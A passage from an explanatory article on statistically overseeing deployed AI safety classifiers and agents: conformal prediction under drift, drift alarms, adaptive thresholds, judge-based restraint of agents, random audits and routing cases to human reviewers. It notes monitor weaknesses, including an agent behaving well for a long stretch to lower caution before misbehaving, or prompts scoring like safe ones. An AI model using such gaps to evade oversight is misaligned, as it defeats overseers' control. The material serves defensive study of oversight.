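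w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was during calibration).

For a new input x, calibration case i counts for a share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is the smallest score q for which the shares of the calibration cases scoring q or less add up to at least 1 − α. The new case's share is w(x) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights, and the method treats its score as infinite. Given the unordered scores described above, each share is the probability that the corresponding score belongs to the new case. With no shift, every share equals 1/(n + 1) and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

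Suppose that 10 of 100 calibration prompts are in Welsh, and that the classifier does so badly on Welsh that these have the ten highest nonconformity scores. At α = 0.1 the ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest Welsh score. A new Welsh prompt has only a 1 in 11 chance of scoring at or below it. If English prompts always score below the threshold, overall coverage is about 91 percent while Welsh makes up 10 percent of traffic, but falls to about 55 percent if Welsh rises to 50 percent.

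The density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for Welsh prompts and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for English ones. With these weights, the threshold becomes the second-highest Welsh score. A new Welsh prompt has a 9/11 probability of scoring at or below that threshold, and overall coverage returns to 91 percent.

The weighted threshold depends heavily on ten prompts. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 36 here, so the 100 weighted cases are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones.

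Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90 percent coverage target. They created a shift by resampling the test cases to change the distributions of two of the five input variables. Ordinary conformal prediction had 82.2 percent coverage, and weighting by the true density ratio raised it to 90.8 percent.

In practice the ratio has to be estimated, usually by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no safety labels. If this classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the estimated ratio is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels out. In the wing test, estimated ratios gave 91.0 percent coverage. But even with only five input variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues had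 to cap its probabilities at 0.99.

An infinite ratio can also be correct. In the opening example, the new traffic never occurred during calibration, so no old case can represent it. The formula then gives the new case all the weight, so the set contains both labels. Capping the ratio can hide this warning that the calibration data don't cover the new traffic.

Unlike fixed weights, estimated ratios guarantee coverage only if they are accurate, even when there has been no shift. Correct average coverage can also hide failures. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that a repair restored average coverage but left the worst-covered classes without adequate protection.

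### Four safety classifiers under drift

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested weighting on four older safety classifiers. Leong fine-tuned two small models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, each with 86 million parameters, on labelled prompts. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

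Leong calibrated each classifier on 300 prompts, with a coverage target of 90 percent, and then measured coverage on three kinds of prompts, 200 of each: jailbreak prompts (written to get around a model's safety training) from public collections, harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased, and harmful prompts with text added by an automated attack.

The first number in each cell below is the change in coverage, in percentage points, from ordinary prompts to the new ones. The second is the further change that weighting produces.

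| Classifier | Coverage before | Public jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased prompts | Prompts with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | −8.5, +16.0 | −51.5, +39.0 | −32.5, +2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | −9.0, +2.0 | −51.5, +0.5 | +2.0, 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | −35.0, +2.0 | −71.5, +1.5 | −26.0, +10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | −22.5, +7.5 | −72.5, +0.5 | −44.5, +6.0 |

Weighting recovered much of DeBERTa's lost coverage on paraphrased prompts but did little for the other three classifiers. The problem was the density ratio, which Leong estimated with a logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings (the 768 to 4,096 numbers that represent a prompt inside the model). With that many numbers and only a few hundred prompts, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so all the weights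 fell to 0.1, the minimum Leong allowed.

Three hundred equal weights have the same effect as no weights. They also give an effective sample size of 300, the highest possible, so an overseer who used effective sample size as a check would have seen nothing wrong.

The original formula would probably have exposed the collapse. Leong gave every new prompt a weight of 1, but Tibshirani and colleagues use the new prompt's own density ratio, which here would presumably have been 10, Leong's maximum. The new prompt's share of the total weight would then be 10/(300 × 0.1 + 10), or 25 percent. This exceeds the 10 percent error rate, so the threshold would be infinite and every set would contain both labels, which would have shown the overseer that the old calibration set was no longer useful.

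Leong partly repaired the estimate by compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most. On the public jailbreak prompts, weighting then raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard, to 88.5 percent, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5 percent. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure how much coverage the compression recovers on the other two kinds of prompt.

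For Text-Moderation, the weights partly collapsed even without a shift. When Leong split ordinary prompts into two random groups, the regression identified the group with 94 percent accuracy on its training prompts but did barely better than chance on held-out ones. An overseer should therefore check a density-ratio estimate on held-out prompts before using it.

The study's main weakness, which Leong acknowledges, is that all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted prompts were harmful. Coverage before the shift is therefore the share of harmless prompts whose prediction set contains "safe", and coverage afterwards is the share of harmful prompts whose prediction set contains "unsafe". These shares could differ widely even without any paraphrasing. Because the calibration set had no harmful prompts, reweighting it could not show how the classifier scores them. To measure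 the effect of paraphrasing, Leong would have had to compare the paraphrases with the original harmful prompts.

About 14 to 20 percent of the sampled paraphrases were refusals from GPT-4o, but they were still counted as harmful prompts. Some of the lost coverage may come from classifiers correctly labeling these refusals as safe.

The gains from weighting are also hard to interpret, because Leong did not measure the size of the sets. DeBERTa's coverage on jailbreak prompts rose to 98.5 percent, higher than before the shift, but this could have happened because it returned both labels much more often. The table shows that a threshold set on harmless prompts can fail badly on harmful ones, but it doesn't show how much drift alone would reduce coverage.

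### An alarm that needs no labels

Leong also tested an alarm that uses only the classifier's scores to detect drift. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, and sounds when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them exceeds a limit. Leong chose the limit by running the alarm on 50 streams of harmless prompts.

Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind. Besides the three kinds above, Leong used harmful prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) and harmful passages inside long harmless texts. The figures come from a revised version of the paper, for which Leong fixed two errors in the detection code and reran all the streams.

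The alarm sounded in every stream. In 86.8 percent of streams, it sounded only after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream of harmless prompts. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 scores. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreak prompts to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish. False alarm rates on the harmless streams ranged from 2.0 to 9.5 percent, depending on the classifier.

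These delays apply to a complete switch from harmless to harmful prompts. Leong simulated smaller changes, using artificial scores modelled on DeBERTa's. The alarm could reliably detect a change only if at least 20 percent of prompts were harmful, and it then took about 365 prompts. A cumulative sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change when 4 percent of prompts were harmful, but it took about 930 prompts, of which about 37 would have been harmful. The simulation started each test at the moment of the change, which a real overseer would not know.

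Ordinary variety in harmless traffic causes false alarms. Leong used DeBERTa to score 3,768 prompts from a safety dataset, general conversations, code, creative writing and longer dialogues. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent, mainly because of the creative writing. Setting the alarm's threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6 percent. An overseer therefore needs to calibrate a drift alarm on real traffic, just like the classifier's threshold.

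The prediction sets can sometimes reveal a shift as well. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models on one dataset and tested them on another, with a target error rate of 10 percent. In all 12 tests, between 96 and 100 percent of the sets were empty, whereas at most about 10 percent should be empty without a shift. An empty set always misses the true label, so coverage was at most 4 percent. The overseer could have detected the problem without any labels by counting the empty sets. That check would miss a classifier that is confidently wrong about new prompts, because its sets would contain a wrong label instead of being empty.

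### Betting against exchangeability

With a fixed limit on a test statistic, the chance of at least one false alarm also grows the longer monitoring runs. Conformal test martingales limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game.

1. When a new case's true label arrives, compute its conformal p-value, which is small if the case's nonconformity score is unusually high. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
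2. Before each p-value arrives, place a bet on it. A bet on low values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, and a bet on high values multiplies it by 0.5 + p.
3. Raise an alarm when the money reaches c times the starting amount.

While the cases are exchangeable, p averages 0.5, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, which e-valuator also relies on, the probability of ever reaching c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. If harder cases then arrive with p-values around 0.1, each bet on low values multiplies the money by about 1.4. A starting amount of 1 passes 100 after 14 such cases. An alarm set at 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off falsely. Since nobody knows in advance which way the p-values will move, the method splits the money among several strategies.

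Standard martingales react to any change, including harmless ones. WATCH runs two of them to avoid this. One looks only at the inputs and measures how far each is from its nearest neighbours. When it detects a change, the other, which uses labels, starts to weight the calibration cases by an estimated density ratio. It then raises an alarm only if the weighted p-values still look wrong. The combination suggests a cause:

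| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | quiet | The inputs changed, and weighting copes with it |
| alarm | alarm | The inputs changed too much for weighting |
| quiet | alarm | The relation between inputs and labels changed |

The diagnosis is uncertain. If both martingales raise an alarm, the labelling standard may have changed along with the inputs. If the martingale on the inputs has not raised an alarm, it may just be slow to detect a change.

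Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and small images. On data from a medical spending survey, they changed the mix of people after the 500th test case, which made prediction easier. Coverage rose, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed its prediction intervals.

When the relation between inputs and labels changed, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 to 190 cases on average in three datasets. A method that tracks how often the prediction sets miss the true label took 537 to 803 cases with the same limit on false alarms. Standard martingales were as fast as WATCH, but they raise more unnecessary alarms.

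The paper's theory needs the assumption that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The first four versions omitted this assumption, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations. The experiments are unaffected because their setting meets the assumption. For an overseer of language models, the estimated density ratio is a bigger concern, since it could collapse as it did in Leong's study.

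### Late changes and a contaminated reference

Standard martingales compare each new case with all earlier ones. After a change, cases of the new kind join the comparison group, so later ones start to look normal. If the alarm has not sounded by then, the evidence of a change gets weaker.

Comparing every new case with a fixed reference set avoids this, but a finite reference set never matches normal traffic exactly, so a bettor could profit from the random differences even when nothing has changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, charge a fee on every bet to cover this error. With 500 reference cases and 95 percent confidence in the reference set, the simplest version of the fee is about 0.06. Bets then make money on average only if the change moves the average rank of new scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.06 from its normal value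 of 0.5.

In the opening example, a tenth of traffic is new. Even if all of it scores higher than every reference case, the average rank is only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The fee is larger than the gain, so the method would probably never detect the change. The bets would become profitable only with more than about 740 reference cases. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probabilities of the next rank given all the earlier ranks and bets against those.

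Long quiet periods create a different problem, because a constant bet loses money to fees while nothing happens and must win it back after the change. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many bettors who begin at different times. The bettor who begins just after the change has lost nothing, but has only a small share of the money. After 4,000 quiet cases, that share must grow roughly 4,000 times more than the whole sum would have had to. At a factor of 1.4 per case, this takes about 25 extra cases. They prove that any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have a delay that grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. In their tests, their method detected changes that followed 4,000 to 8,000 quiet cases two to five times faster than earlier methods did.

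### What does an alarm about drift leave open?

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the classifier may still work as well as before, as in the survey of medical spending. One of Leong's tests illustrates this by accident, because the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters before the classifiers scored it. This left only harmless text in two thirds of the long texts with harmful passages, but the alarm sounded about as quickly as for the other kinds of prompt.

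The monitor's own assumptions can also fail. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a study of forecasting models that adapt during use, points out that a monitor's scores may depend on each other, which violates the exchangeability its guarantee requires. Scores from turns of the same conversation are an obvious example. Leong suggests sampling from separate sessions, which may reduce the dependence but doesn't guarantee exchangeability.

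The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about whether the guarantee still holds. An alarm that uses no labels cannot detect a change in the labelling standard. It also misses an adversary whose prompts get the same scores as ordinary safe ones, and it can take hundreds of prompts to detect new traffic that makes up a small share of the total.

An overseer needs labels for recent cases to find out whether coverage has fallen, and how those cases are chosen matters more than how many there are. In the version of the opening example where 2 percent of traffic is new, a random sample of 200 would contain about four new cases, too few to change the overall figure noticeably. But if the overseer labels prompts that are far from anything in the calibration set, a handful may be enough. If coverage on such prompts were 90 percent, the chance that the prediction sets would miss the correct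 label on all three of three randomly chosen ones would be only 1 in 1,000.

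## Can a threshold that updates during use keep errors at a target?

An overseer who learns the correct label soon after each decision can use it to adjust the threshold straight away, without waiting for an alarm about drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for this. After each case, the error rate used to build the next prediction set changes:

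αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error rate used for case t, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it slightly, which makes them smaller.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much stock prices would move, with a 90 percent coverage target. They examined 12 stocks and reported four, which they chose because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, the fixed rate failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

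### Why the average loss approaches the target

The same idea can control decisions directly, without prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a level of caution λ after each decision. With a larger λ meaning more caution (they use the opposite sign), the rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where η is the step size and ℓₜ is the loss, between 0 and 1. For a safety classifier, the loss could be 1 when an unsafe response reaches a user, and more caution could mean blocking responses at a lower probability of being unsafe.

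At α = 0.05, each error raises λ by 0.95η and each safe decision lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 safe decisions undo one error. If more than one in 20 decisions is an error, λ rises overall.

Adding up all the changes over T decisions gives

average loss = α + (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁) / (ηT).

The average can stay above the target only if λ keeps climbing. Suppose that above some level, λ_safe, losses stop. Once λ passes that level, every loss is 0 and λ falls again, so it never gets more than one step above λ_safe. This gives

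average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + 1) / T.

The argument works for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as enough caution always removes the harm. Prediction sets meet this condition because a set with every label can't miss the true one. Lekeufack and colleagues also allow for systems that need time to become safe, such as a robot that can't stop at once. If the average loss is at or below the target after K cautious steps, K replaces the 1 in the formula.

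If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and η is 0.1, the bound at α = 0.05 is 16 percent after 100 decisions and 6.1 percent after 1,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the level of caution swing more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, for which their bound only guarantees an error rate within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot moving through a crowd collided with pedestrians when the step size was too low, because its caution rose too slowly.

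As with split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are. A system could reach 90 percent coverage by returning {safe, unsafe} nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise, and the overseer would learn nothing from these sets.

### Weaker models that restrain a stronger agent

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, uses several judge models, which can be weaker than the agent.

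1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility. One of the options is a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Each judge model scores every action.
3. The penalty for an action is the sum, over the judges, of the absolute difference between its score and the default's score.
4. The system takes the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty, and picks the default if there is a tie.
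5. Once the overseer knows whether the action did harm, the rule above updates λ.

Suppose the agent gives an action a utility of 0.9 and the default 0.3. Three judges' scores for the two differ by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the penalty is their sum, 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the action is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and beats the default. At λ = 0.75, it is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and ties with the default, so the system picks the default.

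A high enough λ removes all harm here if the default is always harmless and every other action has a penalty above zero. If the judges score a harmful action the same as the default, its penalty is zero and no value of λ can stop it. An action that the judges consider safer than the default is also penalised as much as one they consider more dangerous by the same margin.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, each with a different amount of effort. For about half the problems, the researchers instructed the agent to make the most thorough solution harmful. The least thorough solution was the default. Ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges.

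The last column below is a comparison calculated from the first and last rows. It assumes the system ignores the judges and chooses randomly between the thorough solution and the default, taking the thorough one just often enough to produce the same share of harmful solutions.

| Target | Harmful solutions chosen | Problems solved | Problems solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
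| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The share of harmful solutions stayed close to the target or below it, but the judges contributed little. At the same level of harm, the system solved only about one to four more of the 300 problems than random choice would have. The update rule and the harmless default were mostly what kept harm near the target. This fits another finding in the paper, that the method still tracked its target with a single judge.

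The rule adapted well when the share of problems with a harmful instruction jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through. Its rate of harmful choices stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target, while the rate for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold rose well above the target.

The researchers kept the default solution harmless by never giving the harmful instruction for it. In real use, a misaligned agent might write a harmful default too, so the overseer needs a default from a trusted source.

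The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which players can gain rewards by behaving unethically. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps, targets of 5, 10 and 15 percent led to violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 percent. Without restraint, the rate was 21.5 percent. At the 15 percent target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did unrestrained. Another instance of the agent's model identified the violations, and the default action was the one with the fewest violations. The results therefore show that the method can keep the violations counted by a model near a target, but a person's count may differ.

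### What an average allows

A 5 percent target permits about 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a catastrophe counts as only one error. The overseer can give minor errors a smaller loss, but no single loss can exceed 1. Even the worst outcome therefore raises λ by only 0.95η, and 19 safe decisions lower it by the same amount. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

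Even with a stricter target, the rule becomes more cautious only after an error has done harm, and it keeps reducing caution as long as nothing goes wrong. At α = 0.0001, it takes 9,999 safe decisions to reverse the caution added after one error.

An agent could exploit this by behaving well for a long time before misbehaving. After 1,000 safe decisions at α = 0.05, λ has fallen by 50η, and it would take 53 errors in a row to return λ to its starting value. Setting a minimum value for λ limits the damage. Overman and Bayati used a minimum of zero in the SWE-bench test. The minimum can only add caution, so the upper bound on the average loss still holds.

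### Bounds that hold at every moment

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose contract says that at most 5 percent of the answers released by its medical chatbot may fail a check. A cluster of failures in the first week would break the contract, even if the rest of the year went well. They therefore want a bound on selective risk that holds at all times simultaneously.

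The method runs the betting test described earlier on each of 15 confidence thresholds, and certifies a threshold when its running total reaches a limit. The system uses the least strict certified threshold and releases nothing until there is one. By Ville's inequality, if a threshold's error rate is above the target, its running total is unlikely ever to reach the limit.

With high probability, selective risk then stays below the target plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers, so the guarantee is weak at first. It also assumes that a threshold that was safe when certified stays safe. If the model may get worse, the overseer has to restart the totals at intervals, and each restart cancels all existing certificates.

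Certification can take a long time when the target is strict. With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the limit is 600. Under the paper's betting formula, reaching 600 takes just over 100 answers without a failure at a 20 percent target, and about 2,300 at a 5 percent target. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the totals on calibration data.

In the main tests, on eight sets of questions, the method never exceeded its error target and released between 29 and 72 percent of answers at the highlighted targets. When the questions were put in 16 deliberately difficult orders, the method again stayed within its target, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded it in 15 of the 16. That comparison is harsh on adaptive conformal inference, which guarantees only a long-run average and controls a different error rate. The new method released no answers in nine of the 16 orders, although the paper's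 abstract describes it as releasing some in every test.

The method requires a check of every answer, including those it withholds. If the check can run before release, an overseer can withhold whatever fails, so the guarantee is more useful when verdicts arrive later or checking every answer is impractical. For the latter case, Khosravi and Huo show that the guarantee still holds if the overseer checks a random share of answers, but checking a tenth of them can make certification take up to ten times as long.

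Guarantees like this are usually called *anytime-valid*. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops one for prediction sets whose calibration set keeps growing, so an overseer can check the results after every new label without weakening the guarantee.

### When the outcome arrives late, or is wrong

An overseer may learn only weeks later that an approved action did harm. Overman and Bayati prove that if feedback arrives at most D decisions late, the bound on the average loss over T decisions rises by about D/T. With a delay of 500 decisions, the increase is 5 percentage points after 10,000 decisions and 0.05 points after a million. The system can still repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before the first reports arrive.

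Some outcomes never arrive because nobody has time to follow every case. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) studies an overseer who can keep only a limited number of cases open. The method picks cases to follow at random and gives each observed outcome more weight the less likely the overseer was to see it. Over 100,000 decisions, with outcomes taking up to 100 decisions to arrive, following every case adds about 0.1 percentage points to the bound. Following only one case at a time adds about 20 points, while following up to seven at a time adds about 1.5.

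Reported outcomes can also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies this problem for prediction sets. Overman and Bayati show that random mistakes in both directions average out over time, but mistakes in one direction do not. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, the true rate can be 10 percent while the rule holds the reported rate at 5 percent.

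### Labels that exist only for reviewed cases

In many oversight systems, people review only the cases the software flags. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses for review, and 90 of the other 9,000 are unsafe. Nobody labels those 90, so the overseer sees no errors among the responses that went out automatically.

An update rule that counts a missing label as a success would then loosen the threshold. Fewer cases would go to review, and the overseer would see even fewer errors. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which combines an automatic check that uses few resources with a reliable one that uses many, warns that a system can come to accept almost everything while receiving almost no feedback.

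Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when AI scores determine which cases people audit, a simple estimate that ignores this selection can stay wrong no matter how many audits are done. In simulations from *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), adaptive conformal inference kept coverage on target for the outcomes a system recorded, but coverage was well below target once the outcomes left unrecorded by the system's choices were included.

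The problem is even harder when people choose the cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person choosing may rely on information missing from the record. A moderator who opens a conversation because it seems odd has found a useful case, but nobody can say how likely that case was to be chosen.

### Random audits with known probabilities

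The overseer can correct for missing labels by also reviewing some unflagged cases at random, with a probability fixed in advance. If that probability is 2 percent, each error found counts as 50. In the example above, the overseer would review about 180 of the 9,000 unflagged responses and find about two of the 90 unsafe ones.

The estimate is right on average but very uncertain. With a 2 percent audit, its standard deviation is about 66 errors, while the true number of errors is 90. A 10 percent audit reduces the standard deviation to about 28 but requires 900 reviews.

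An update rule can use the same weights by dividing each update by the probability of seeing the label. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version of online conformal prediction that does this. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) describes a method for deciding case by case whether to ask for a label, with a guarantee that holds throughout.

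Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to limit the share of an AI system's errors that escape review. A person reviews every decision whose confidence is below a threshold, and each of the others with a small probability γ. The threshold moves only when a review finds an error:

- An error below the threshold lowers it by αη.
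- An error found in a random audit raises it by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error found in ordinary review moves the threshold by 0.1η and an error found in a random audit moves it by 17η, so one audit error outweighs 169 review errors. The audit step is so large because most errors above the threshold go unseen.

The share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors the AI system makes. With η = γ = 0.05, this bound falls to 1 percentage point at 4,000 expected errors. A system that makes one error in 1,000 decisions would reach that point after four million decisions.

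Gibbs and colleagues offer another version for rare errors, which limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. With the same settings, it comes within 1 percentage point of its target after 4,000 decisions. But this guarantee is much weaker, because a system that makes an error in 0.1 percent of decisions meets a 1 percent target even if nobody reviews anything.

The tests of the three methods used two sets of responses to harmful requests, which people had already labelled. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" verdicts served as the confidence score. On the larger set, with 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On the smaller set, with 1,361 responses, it was slightly too high for two of the three methods. The smaller set had only about 286 unsafe responses, so with the settings above, the bound would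 allow a gap of 14 percentage points.

The theory assumes that reviewers are always right, and it doesn't guarantee that random audits will prevent a particular disaster. If the overseer audits 5 percent of high-confidence decisions, a catastrophic action with a high confidence score has a 95 percent chance of going ahead without review.

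## Which cases should go to a human reviewer, and how many?

Chow's rule, described earlier, is to send a case to a person when the expected loss from acting on it automatically is greater than the loss from a review. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to letting an unsafe action through and a loss of 1 to a review, and p is the probability that the action is unsafe. If the reviewer is always right, a review has the lower expected loss when 50p > 1, or when p is above 2 percent.

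If the software can also block actions, the range of p that goes to review has an upper limit. Suppose that blocking a safe action carries a loss of 5. The expected loss from blocking is then 5(1 − p), which is less than the loss from a review when p is above 80 percent. People should therefore review actions with p between 2 and 80 percent.

Reviewers also miss some unsafe actions. If a reviewer catches a share r of the unsafe actions they see, a review saves 50pr, and the lower limit on p becomes 1/(50r). A reviewer who catches half of them should see only actions with at least a 4 percent chance of being unsafe.

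The rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's raw score seldom is one. The overseer can estimate p as the share of past cases with similar scores that were unsafe, but near a 2 percent limit this takes many labels. With 1,000 labelled cases in a score band, an estimate of 2 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

On Gupta's support tickets, with a cost of 1 for sorting a ticket by hand and 5 for a wrong route, abstaining under this rule cut the average cost per ticket from 0.763 to 0.472. Wrong routes contributed about 0.175 to the new average, so people must have sorted about 30 percent of the tickets. With prompted language models, however, the rule sent nearly every ticket to a person. In seven of eight combinations of model and prompt, no ticket reached the 80 percent probability needed for automatic routing, even after recalibration. The eighth combination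 routed 19 of 1,000 tickets automatically.

### Two-label sets ignore the costs

At the threshold of 0.70 from the first example, a prediction set contains both labels when the classifier's probability of "unsafe" is between 0.30 and 0.70. That range depends on the error rate α and the classifier's past scores, but not on how harmful a miss would be or how much effort a review takes.

Escalating only two-label sets can therefore send too few cases to human reviewers. If the probabilities are accurate, an action with a 25 percent chance of being unsafe gets the set {safe} and goes ahead, with an expected loss of 12.5, whereas a review has a loss of 1. With a more accurate classifier and a threshold of 0.35, no set contains both labels, so no cases go to a reviewer.

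The same policy can also send too many cases to reviewers. In a service where a miss costs only twice as much as a review, the break-even probability is 50 percent. The policy would still send responses with probabilities between 30 and 50 percent to reviewers, although reviewing them costs more on average than the misses it would prevent.

An overseer could lower α until the two-label range starts at 2 percent. With a single threshold, though, the range would then run up to 98 percent, even though blocking is cheaper above 80 percent. Separate thresholds for the two labels can keep "unsafe" in the set from 2 percent upwards and "safe" up to 80 percent. The costs then determine the thresholds, and the overseer has to measure the resulting coverage.

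### How many reviews does an alarm create?

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 safe actions and 100 unsafe ones a day. A monitor that flags 1 percent of the safe actions and 90 of the unsafe ones raises 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones, so about 8 percent of its alarms are real. At the costs above, and with perfect reviewers, reviewing every alarm costs 1,090 a day and prevents harm worth 4,500.

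Now suppose only ten actions a day are unsafe and the monitor flags nine. The reviews cost 1,009 and prevent harm worth 450, so reviewing every alarm is no longer worthwhile, even though the monitor is as good as before. At two minutes per review, the queue takes about 35 hours of work a day in both cases.

When more cases are worth reviewing than people can review, the overseer should start with the reviews likely to prevent the most harm. If the team can do 200 reviews and the 200th case on the list has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the cutoff for review is effectively 10 percent instead of 2 percent. The next review would prevent about 5 units of harm at a cost of 1, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer.

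### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that every review is equally good, but people are better at some cases than at others. In learning to defer, a second model estimates how likely a person is to be right about each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with plain rejection, which depends only on the classifier's confidence.

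If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to give each case to the classifier or reviewer most likely to decide it correctly. Suppose a classifier has a 70 percent chance of being right about a Welsh prompt, and a reviewer who reads no Welsh has a 55 percent chance. Plain rejection might send the prompt to that reviewer because the classifier's confidence is low. Learning to defer would leave it with the classifier or send it to a Welsh speaker.

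Without a workload limit, the rule could send every case to the best reviewer. Alves and colleagues' method, DeCCaF, addresses this in three steps.

1. Train a classifier on the cases themselves.
2. Train a model of the reviewers on their past decisions. One reviewer's decision per case is enough, whereas most earlier methods for teams needed every reviewer to decide every training case.
3. For each batch, such as a day's cases, search for the assignment with the best expected result that keeps everyone within their capacity.

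The method uses reviewers' capacities only in its last step, so the overseer can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier only for the cases it will decide itself, because if reviewers are unavailable, it will have to decide the cases it is worst at.

DeCCaF was tested on applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts and six combinations of alert rate and error costs. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average, about the same as its lead over an earlier method for teams. In one of the six settings, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, the comparison with random assignment was inconclusive. In both settings with that cost ratio, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones. An overseer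 who counts a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm should check for the same failure before relying on such a model.

A system like this tends to give the best reviewers the hardest cases, which makes their records look worse. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases. Results on those cases allow a fair comparison between reviewers and show whether a reviewer's judgement has changed.

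### What happens when reviewers tire?

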